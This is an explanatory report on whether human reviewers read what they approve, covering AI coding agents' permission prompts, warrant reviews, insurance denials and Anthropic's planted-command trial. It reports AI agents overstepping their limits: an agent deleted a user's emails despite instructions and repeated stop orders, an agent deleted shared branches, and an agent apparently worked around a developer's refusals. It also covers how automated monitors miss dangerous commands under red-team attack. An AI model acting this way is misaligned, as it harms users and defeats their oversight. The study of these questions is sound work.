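# Human approval of consequential automated actions: do reviewers read what they approve?

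## Approval steps for irreversible actions and how to measure them

At an approval step, software holds an action until a person allows or refuses it. Designers put approval steps before actions that can do serious damage, especially irreversible ones. An action is irreversible if its effects are impossible to undo, or far harder to undo than to prevent. Deleting the only copy of a file is irreversible, and so is deleting a database that a team could rebuild with a month of work. Many approval steps show the reviewer one action at a time (single-item approval), while others present a batch of actions or a whole plan.

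Approval steps are older than AI. A bank's payment system can hold a transfer that one employee has entered until a second employee releases it. Prescribing software can pause an order for a drug that interacts badly with another until the doctor cancels the order or overrides the warning. Before police search a house, a judge reads an officer's application for a warrant and approves or refuses it.

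AI agents have brought approval steps into ordinary office and programming work. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that read files, run commands or send messages in response to the model's output.

### One request from start to finish

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an AI coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

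With an approval step in place, the model first proposes the delete command by writing a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and contains the command. The branches are still intact because the model only produces text, and a separate program has to execute the command.

That program compares the call with its rules. In the Manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the program stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, catalogued the triggers that products used as of April 2026. Some products ask about every action, some ask only when an action would leave a sandbox (a closed-off area that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach), and others ask only when a command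 matches a list of dangerous patterns.

Next the request appears on a screen. It may be little more than "Allow this action?", or it may show the raw command, the command with an explanation of the risk, or a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after. Wang and colleagues found that the everyday per-command prompt usually shows a single line of raw command. For the branch deletion, that line would name the branches but not show whether a colleague still works on one of them or whether another copy exists. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed 115, and concluded that permission systems should make it clearer whether an action is reversible.

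The person then allows or refuses the action. Many products also offer "always allow", which approves this action and all later ones of the same class. A few let the person edit the command first. If the person allows it, the program executes the command and the server deletes the branches. If the person refuses, the refusal goes back to the model as text, and the model may propose something else.

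### An enforced gate and an instruction to ask first

The hold works because the model cannot run the command by itself. Whatever text the model produces, the surrounding program waits for the person's answer. A user can also type "confirm before acting" into the chat, but no program enforces that instruction. It is part of the model's input text, and the model will usually, but not always, follow it.

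In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, although she had told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." According to Willison (2026), which reproduces her account and describes her screenshot, she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 PM and ordered it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it kept issuing commands to delete mail. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. The agent later replied that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails (Hindustan Times, *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*).

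Yue's explanation was compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session exceeds that limit, the agent software replaces earlier material with a shorter summary. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left the instruction out. This is her own diagnosis, but it is plausible. The agent did reply, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", but that is poor evidence against her diagnosis because her question had just restated the instruction. Either way, her setup had no check between the model's output and the mailbox.

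To prevent a repeat, the agent wrote a rule into a memory file to show the plan and get approval before executing. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that such a file survives compaction, but the rule still works only if the model follows it. Tom's Hardware also reports that readers told Yue OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop" message. If they were right, that word alone would have triggered an enforced control that her longer messages did not.

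Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, takes the email case as a sign that an instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and describes a gate that enforces one. A small program between the agent and its tools intercepts every call and either forwards it, blocks it or prompts the user to decide. It also prompts the user when it cannot classify a tool with confidence. The gate can still fail because it classifies each tool from the name and description that the tool's developer supplied. If it confidently mislabels a tool, it can forward a dangerous call without prompting the user.

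Products mix the two mechanisms, and users cannot always see which one is in use. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 14 layers of written policy in production systems relied on the model to comply with its own instructions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested the Claude chatbot with the permission for email drafts set to "Needs approval". Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser log showed the call marked as requiring no approval. They reproduced this on at least three occasions in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but users who wanted to be asked every time could not ensure it, because the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked".

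### How common approval steps are, and what EU law requires

Wang and colleagues found an approval step in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents by hand, and four asked the user for approval at least some of the time. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, controls a remote browser. They found no way to set permissions for it, and it opened Gmail, which would have required permission locally. By contrast, of the 21 permission systems proposed in research that Michael and Roesner reviewed (not the same 21 systems that Wang and colleagues examined), only three rely on the user to judge actions as they come up.

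Both surveys count what products offer, not what people use. Wang and colleagues, working from public documentation, wrote that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe, but that claim is already out of date. As of November 2026, Claude Code's interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode by default, according to its documentation. In that mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Users can still write rules that force a prompt, and no mode automatically approves certain delete commands, such as one that would erase the user's home directory.

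Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act's high-risk category includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and policing. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself), override or disregard an output, and halt the system.

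Article 14 requires that human oversight be possible, but in general it does not require a person to approve each action. The one clear exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with some exemptions for policing and border control. An ordinary coding agent falls outside Article 14 unless somebody uses it for a listed high-risk purpose.

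Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not bind anyone yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's high-risk duties (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 14 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

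### Four measures

Article 14 calls for effective oversight without giving a number for it. Four quantities describe how a reviewer performs:

- **Approval rate**: the share of all requests that the reviewer allows.
- **Catch rate**: the share of requests that should be refused which the reviewer does refuse.
- **False rejection rate**: the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer refuses.
- **Review time**: the time between a request appearing and the reviewer's decision.

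The approval rate is the easiest to collect, since any log of decisions contains it. It depends on the catch rate *c*, the false rejection rate *f* and the mix of requests. With *D* dangerous and *S* safe requests,

approval rate = 1 − (*cD* + *fS*) / (*D* + *S*).

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and that reviewers never refuse a safe one. A perfect reviewer refuses all 10 and approves 99.0% of requests. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the dangerous requests, a measured rate whose source is given under "How often reviewers stop a dangerous request", refuses 1.36 on average and approves about 99.9% of all requests. Someone who approves everything without reading it has an approval rate of 100%, one percentage point higher than the perfect reviewer's.

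The approval rate is even less informative when reviewers also refuse safe requests by mistake. The last reviewer in the table refuses ten safe requests and approves every dangerous one, yet has the same approval rate as the perfect reviewer.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused (of 10) | Safe requests refused (of 990) | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
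| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Catches 13.6% | 1.36 | 0 | 13.6% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses only safe requests | 0 | 10 | 0% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code prompts. An approval rate doesn't show which requests users refused, so it can't prove click-through (approval without reading enough of the request to judge it), though people often cite it as proof. If ten of every 1,000 requests were dangerous, the 70 refusals could include all ten or none of them. Users also refuse safe commands because they want the agent to try something else.

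Approval rates are also not comparable across settings with different shares of bad requests. In Yan's experiment, participants supervised 18 actions of a simulated agent, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 11, or 61%.

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which requests were bad. Yan scripted the requests and so knew which were bad, as does any investigator who uses planted requests, which are known bad requests inserted to see whether reviewers stop them. But such tests are less realistic. When more than a third of the requests are bad, reviewers have reason to stay alert, and there is little time for habituation, the weaker response that follows repeated exposure to the same prompt.

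Collecting real cases avoids that but introduces a different bias. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. But the cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excluded dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may well be the hardest to catch.

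### Review time as a limit on reading

Review time limits how much of a request the reviewer can have read, though it doesn't show whether the decision was right. An adult reads ordinary prose at roughly four words a second. At that speed, a reviewer who decides after *t* seconds has read at most 4*t* / *W* of a request containing *W* words, capped at 100%. For example, a 60-word request to delete a dozen branches takes 15 seconds to read, so a reviewer who approves it after 3 seconds has read at most 12 words, a fifth of the text.

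The limit can identify requests that were approved too quickly to have been read in full, but it can't confirm that reviewers read the others, since someone who takes two minutes may have been doing something else. A quick approval isn't always careless either, because the reviewer may have watched the agent work and known what was coming, or may need only the command and its target to decide. *W* should therefore count only the words needed for the decision, and four words a second is probably too fast a reading rate for code or unfamiliar file paths.

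Wang and colleagues note that a single coding task can trigger dozens of prompts. Reading 40 prompts of 60 words each would take ten minutes at about 240 words per minute, while approving each after 3 seconds would take two minutes.

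## How much of each request reviewers read

Utah's courts record to the second how long judges spend on each search warrant request, so researchers can compare that time with the time needed to read the request. Internal documents from a US health insurer also include review times. For AI coding agents, most of the evidence is approval rates and developers' accounts of their own habits, which are less informative about how much reviewers read.

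### Search warrants in Utah

A police officer who wants a warrant writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, and submits it through the state's e-Warrants system. The judge on call decides whether it shows probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The recorded time runs from when the judge opens the document until the judge approves the warrant, or denies it and gives a reason. This is the most time the judge can have spent reading, since it includes any time spent editing the warrant or doing something else while the document was open.

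*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) is the largest quantitative study of warrants so far. It covers 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020, reviewed by nearly 120 judges. The median review took 3 minutes 3 seconds, and judges finished 3,684 reviews (11%) within a minute. For approvals alone, the median was 2 minutes 50 seconds, and the fastest tenth took 57 seconds or less.

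Judges approved 93.56% of first submissions and 98.14% once resubmissions are included. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that the first figure leaves out applications that officers withdrew. Adding the 1,171 withdrawn first submissions to the total lowers the approval rate to 90.0%.

The median approved affidavit is 979 words long. At four words a second, a judge who approves it in 2:50 can have read at most 680 words, or 69%. A judge who approves it in 57 seconds can have read at most 228 words, less than a quarter. Judges probably read legal text faster than most adults, so the researchers also tried speeds of 350 to 650 words per minute. At 350, reading the median affidavit takes 2:48, just under 2:50. At 650, a judge can read about 620 words in 57 seconds, and at least three quarters of approved affidavits are longer than that, though the quickest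 reviews may involve a disproportionate number of short affidavits.

Some of those words don't matter to the decision, because every affidavit contains standard wording and most describe the officer's training and career. When the researchers used a language model to pick out only the facts of each case, the median length fell to 465 words. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the model tended to miss relevant facts. Reading 465 words takes just under two minutes at four words a second.

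De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of the warrants they approved. That is right if a proper review means reading the whole affidavit at an ordinary pace. If reading the facts once is enough, the typical judge had time to do so, and only the faster reviews clearly fell short.

If judges read affidavits in full, longer ones should take longer to review, but across individual warrants they hardly do. The correlation between word count and review time is 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Counting only the facts gives 0.066. The researchers treat this as evidence against full reading, but their figures for warrants that concern a single type of crime look different. The last column below is the median length divided by the median time. The column leaves out drug warrants because only 31 fell into that category.

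| Type of approved warrant | Median length (words) | Median review time | Implied speed (words per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent crime | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| All approved warrants | 979 | 2:50 | 346 |

Judges typically spent longer on the types of warrant with longer affidavits, at a fairly steady implied speed. But individual times varied so much that the correlation between length and time was near zero, and length was a poor guide to how long a judge would spend on any one affidavit. The correlation is also sensitive to outliers. The researchers dropped reviews of more than 60 hours but kept a 43-hour approval, which presumably took that long because somebody left the document open. Even among reviews of ten minutes or less, they saw no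 consistent ratio of time to length.

A very short review can have an innocent explanation. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018), whose reporting inspired the study, described a five-page affidavit that a judge in Ogden viewed for 34 seconds before he let police put a GPS tracker on a suspected drug dealer's car. That is enough time to read about 136 words, or half a double-spaced page. Court officials suggested that in such cases the judge may have already read and denied an earlier version, or the officer may have submitted several warrants with the same facts.

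De Figueiredo and colleagues tested both explanations. Counting only first submissions raised the median approval time by three seconds. Removing affidavits that closely resembled another one lowered it to about 2 minutes 38 seconds. They also left out warrants for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers, which are short and formulaic, and the median rose by only 21 seconds.

The researchers could not rule out that judges stop reading once they have seen enough to establish probable cause, but they think this is unlikely to explain the results. They also consider stopping early risky, because facts later in an affidavit can undermine earlier ones, and the judge may approve a search for items that the facts do not justify.

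Denials took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds, more than twice as long as approvals. In principle they could be quicker, because a judge can refuse a warrant over one missing element but needs all of them to approve it. The researchers infer that judges expect to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. Some of the extra time must go to writing, since a judge has to give a reason for a denial before the clock stops. Denied affidavits may also have been longer, but nobody can check, because the court administration told the researchers that it does not keep denied affidavits.

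Review times also differ between judges in the same district, in some cases by a factor of seven. This gap is hard to explain by efficiency alone, because judges in one district should receive similar applications over time. The researchers also read a random sample of approved affidavits and found some that were unconstitutionally vague and others with important errors that the judge had missed. They did not establish how many of all the applications deserved refusal, so the share of those that judges caught cannot be calculated from the study.

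Members of Utah's judiciary dispute the conclusions, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). The researchers concede that they have no standard for how long a review should take, and they do not attribute the short review times to poor judging. Judges on warrant duty also handle arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions in the same shift. Fast review also predates electronic systems. Richard Van Duizend and others observed 84 warrant proceedings for a study published in 1985, and the median decision took 2 minutes 12 seconds.

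### Claim denials at Cigna

In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum described a much faster approval step at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's software, PXDX (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepts for each diagnosis. If the test or treatment is not on the list for that diagnosis, the software flags the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

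Someone reading four words a second would read about five words in 1.2 seconds. Probably nobody looked at any one claim for even that long, because the doctors signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Former employees said that the doctors did not see patient records, and Alan Muney, whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

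One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. That comes to 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but a minute each would have taken more than 2,000 hours, about six times what a full-time employee works in two months.

The Cigna doctors signed in batches, so the figures are weak evidence about reviewers who approve requests one at a time, where each request at least appears on the screen. But if ProPublica's account is right, a company's records can list a named doctor's decision on every claim even though the doctor read nothing about the patients.

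Cigna had a financial reason not to have reviewers read each request. Former executives said that an ordinary medical denial, which goes through a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. For cheap tests, paying the claim cost less. Muney said that reviewing each rejection manually would have required hiring many more medical directors.

This matters because the list can be wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. In a letter from Dopke, Cigna refused to pay on the grounds that the test was not medically necessary. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, even though such a test is how a doctor would have found one. Cigna paid only after an outside reviewer examined the records and judged the test necessary.

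Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. ProPublica reported that a congressional committee, in a May 2023 request to Cigna for documents, noted that customers of its Medicare Advantage plans appeal about one in five denials and win about 80% of those appeals. The 80% figure can't be used as an error rate for PXDX, because those denials concerned requests to cover treatment in advance and because people probably appeal the denials most likely to be wrong.

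Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said PXDX exists to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say the system lets doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happen after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. The company declined to give further details.

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse its doctors of denying thousands of insurance claims in bulk "without meaningful medical review." According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge later ruled partly for Cigna, finding that some of the legal claims came too late and that three plaintiffs lacked standing to argue that Cigna's PXDX system had denied their treatment.

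Three filings in the Cigna case in 2026 have not settled what the doctors read. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August dismissed one of the three remaining named plaintiffs. In another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated 24 August, the parties reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that they had agreed to question its witnesses only once for this case and a parallel one in Connecticut. On 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

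### Approval and rejection rates in Claude Code

Anthropic has published approval rates for Claude Code but no review times. The 93% acceptance rate it reported for permission prompts dates from March 2026. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%.

The fall in refusals from 7 in 100 to 3 over those five months is not evidence of a trend towards less careful review, because neither post describes the sample, the period or the method of calculation. A difference in method alone could produce a larger gap. Suppose that one user approves all 900 of her prompts and nine others each approve 8 out of 10. Pooling all the prompts gives an approval rate of 98%, while averaging the ten users' rates gives 82%. The mix of prompts may also have changed, since prompts drop out of the count when users choose "always allow" or switch to auto mode.

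Users approve 97% of Claude Code's single permission requests, and Anthropic infers that many approve by reflex. The approval rate alone cannot show that, but Claude Code also sometimes presents a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of plans, against 3% of single requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more.

People may well read plans more carefully than single commands, but they also reject plans for reasons that have little to do with careful reading. A plan is an early draft, and sending it back is a normal way to ask for a different approach. By the time a single command appears, the user has often settled on the approach and only needs to decide whether this step belongs in it. Refusing one command is also a poor way to change direction. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The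 agent eventually stopped asking and carried on, and the developer believed it had found a way around the refusals.

A plan also contains more to object to. Suppose that a user objects to any given step 3% of the time, whether it appears alone or within a plan, and rejects a plan if they object to at least one step. If the objections are independent, the chance of rejecting a plan with *n* steps is

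1 − 0.97^*n*,

which reaches about 39% when *n* is 16. A user who paid exactly the same attention to every step would then produce both of Anthropic's figures. Many plans are probably shorter than that, and objections to steps in the same plan are unlikely to be independent, so this may not be what happened. But it means that the gap between 39% and 3% does not by itself establish a difference in attention.

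The 39% suggests a rough minimum for how often users read at least some of a plan. A user has to know roughly what a plan proposes to reject it as the wrong one, so most of those rejections probably followed some reading. Approvals don't provide a similar minimum, because a user can approve a plan without knowing what it proposes.

Anthropic could compare users' attention to plans and commands more directly by publishing review time per word for each, or by planting the same flaw in both and measuring how often users catch it. It has run a planted-request test on single commands, and the results are in the section "How often reviewers stop a dangerous request".

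### What developers say about their own reading

Salerno and colleagues asked developers how they handle permission requests and let them choose several answers. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. Some said that they look mainly at one part of the request, with 31.8% checking the named file and 25.2% focusing on the command or title. These groups overlap. For example, someone may read an unfamiliar command carefully and skim a familiar one.

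These answers are compatible with Anthropic's 97% approval rate, but so are many others. If everybody received the same number of requests and the 20.6% who approve by default never refused one, the rest would have to refuse only 3.8% of theirs to bring the overall approval rate to 97%. If only the 47.7% who say they read carefully ever refused, they would have to refuse 6.3%. Both refusal rates are plausible for people who read every word and for people who glance at the command and occasionally dislike it.

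Respondents also answered differently depending on how the question was worded. While 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 70.1% said later in the same questionnaire that they pay close attention to permissions. Similarly, 33.6% said that they have become less careful about requests over time, but only 25.2% described their attention as limited or declining. People may mean different things by attention and reading, but the gap of more than 20 percentage points between the first two figures suggests that the 47.7% is a loose estimate. Salerno and colleagues think that the 33.6% is probably too low, because respondents are reporting their own carelessness.

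The sample may not be typical either. The researchers recruited volunteers through their own contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and other social networks, and acknowledge that people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to take part.

In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Fewer, 30.8%, said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention if reviewers can recognise a risky request at a glance. They may not be able to if the prompt is one line of raw command and the deletion happens inside a script that the command runs. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected.

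If three quarters of users look more closely at deletions, logs should have longer review times for those prompts, and probably more refusals. Anthropic's published rates do not separate deletions from routine commands, so nobody outside the company can use them to check the survey.

Interviewees gave practical reasons for not reading everything. One said there are too many requests to go through. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. A developer who does nothing else between prompts can read about 40 words in ten seconds. Several interviewees pay less attention when the agent runs in a sandbox, because they rely on the sandbox to contain mistakes.

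Other developers may skim the requests because they prefer to check the work afterwards. In the survey, 52.3% said that they review the result once the agent has finished. Checking afterwards is reasonable when the agent edits a file whose earlier versions the project keeps. It does not help when the agent has deleted the only copy of something, because the approval step was the last chance to prevent the deletion.

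### Gaze and comments in code review

Eye tracking records where people look and for how long, so it does not rely on self-reports. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah and colleagues (2026) used it to study developers reviewing code labelled as written by a language model. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, developers looked at the labelled code for longer and changed how they reviewed it, but did not review it more thoroughly overall. Their behaviour also differed from what they had said they would do.

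That difference is another reason to be cautious about survey answers such as the 47.7%. The longer gaze is a reason to be cautious about timings too, since a developer may look at a line for longer out of suspicion, or because the code is hard to follow, without checking any more of the program. Gaze is better evidence than review time that someone looked at the text, but it does not prove that they understood it.

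The results probably overstate how closely developers read permission prompts. Participants in an eye-tracking study know they are being recorded. Their task is also to find faults in code, whereas a permission prompt interrupts a developer who is trying to do something else.

Pull requests provide evidence from everyday work. They are proposed changes to a project's code, which a maintainer accepts by merging them. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests in open-source projects. According to Salerno and colleagues, the study found that those with an AI co-author were merged faster than those written by people alone and drew fewer recorded comments and reviews.

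Maintainers may be reading the AI-assisted changes less closely, but there are other possible explanations. The changes may be smaller, more routine, or have fewer faults to comment on. Maintainers may also discuss them privately, leaving no public record. Merge time is a much looser upper limit on reading time than Utah's clock, because it usually includes the wait before anyone opens the request. A fairer test would compare changes of similar size and risk reviewed by the same maintainers, and would measure time from when a maintainer first opened each one.

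## How often reviewers stop a dangerous request

Approving a planted request has to be harmless, so the software either discards the action or runs it in an isolated test environment. A full test also measures how many ordinary requests the same people refuse, because someone who refuses everything would catch every planted request.

### Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran a planted-request test on Claude Code's permission prompts and published the results in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved it.

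Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6% with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result doesn't show whether one tester in seven reads every prompt or every tester reads about one prompt in seven. An employer could choose better reviewers in the first case but would have to change the prompts in the second.

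The automated reviewer in auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%) of the same commands. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that a tester had refused. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
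| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers in this trial seldom caught dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed, although a common argument for human approval is that people notice what software doesn't. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through (5.2%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (14.6%). If the two had made their mistakes independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from the automated reviewer's 89.0% to 89.6%.

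However, the overlap could come from a few commands. Anthropic's post does not list the commands or give the number of distinct ones. If the testers saw the same dozen commands repeatedly, one that looked harmless to both people and software could account for most of the 116.

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in care that comes with repeated approval requests. But fatigue during the session explains few of the misses. If every tester had kept to the early rate of 17%, they would have refused about 179 commands, 36 more than they did, and would still have approved the other 874, which is 96% of the number they actually approved.

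Even the fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue. Anthropic does not say that it randomized either session length or the point at which the dangerous command appeared. Testers who click through prompts quickly may reach their fiftieth sooner, so the late group may contain more people who would have missed the command at any point. But professional testers may have clicked through thousands of prompts in earlier jobs, so repetition may have caused some of the early misses too.

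### How far the 13.6% applies elsewhere

Because the testers were not working on their own projects, they had less reason to read the prompt than a developer whose own files are at risk. They also did not know the codebase, so they may have been unable to tell which files mattered. Both conditions probably lowered the share of dangerous requests they caught.

Other features of the trial probably raised the 13.6% figure. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was clearly dangerous. It also replaced whatever the agent had proposed, so it may have had nothing to do with the work in progress. An agent's real mistakes often look like part of the job. The deletion of old branches described earlier followed from the user's own instruction, and a reviewer could have read every word of the command without seeing the problem. The figure is therefore a poor estimate for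 any particular workplace and could be too high or too low.

Anthropic tested its own product and published the figures in the post announcing auto mode as the default. It designed the automated reviewer to block irreversible and destructive actions, so a set of clearly destructive commands would favor it. The reviewer's results on other sets are of the same order. It missed 17% of the 52 real actions in Anthropic's earlier test. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic had seen some of those examples while making the changes.

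More seriously, Anthropic gives no false rejection rate from this trial for either the testers or the automated reviewer. Someone who refused one prompt in seven at random, without reading any, would have caught 14.3% of the dangerous commands on average, more than the testers did. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused ordinary prompts at that rate, they were four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, so at least some of them were reading. The automated reviewer's 89% is just as hard to judge without knowing how much legitimate work it would have blocked.

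Trials with a different design can have much higher catch rates. Bad actions were far more common in Yan's experiment, and among its first 94 participants, those who had to approve every action refused 59.7% of those that overstepped. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* can also measure false rejections, because its 2026 trial presented both unsafe and legitimate requests to 80 volunteers (see "What the request tells the reviewer" for the results).

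Anthropic also studied real use, where users had something to lose. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. A 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, which holds the live data a service depends on. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action at that level or above that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

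This is some evidence that the difference carries over to real work, but users choose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manual ones, the 2.4% would be lower even if auto mode were no safer. A manual session can also contain a harmful command that nobody reviewed, because the user had clicked "always allow" for that class of command.

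Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic itself recommends that users manually review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. An engineer who knows the system and would have to repair it may well do better than a tester in a mock environment. The trial does not show how often such engineers catch dangerous commands, so it neither supports nor undermines the recommendation.

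### Silent defects in finished code

Reviewers might miss fewer problems if they saw more than a one-line command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people the full requirements, the code and a panel for running it. Each participant used a coding agent to write six short Python functions and decided when each function was ready to hand over. The agent edited the file directly, so participants approved finished work rather than a proposed action.

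Two of the six functions were correct. Two had a blatant defect, which made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. The other two had a silent defect, meaning the code broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39% (one other task had no usable result). The rate varied by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. It also rose with self-rated Python skill, from 16.7% for beginners to 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants with more experience of AI agents did no better.

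Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that people tend to lump together as oversight:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, measured by their own ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what they visibly did to check, such as running the code, rereading the requirements or questioning the agent.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they found and fixed the defect.

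The researchers traced how far each review of a silent defect got. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the second round.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (of 36) | Round 2 (of 35) | Total (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
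| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

An activity log would record extra checking in 92% of these reviews, but most of the reviews failed. Of the 43 failures, 6 involved no extra checking and 23 involved only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own work. In 5 more, the participant tested for a plausible problem that was not there. In another 5, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen, and in the remaining 4, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

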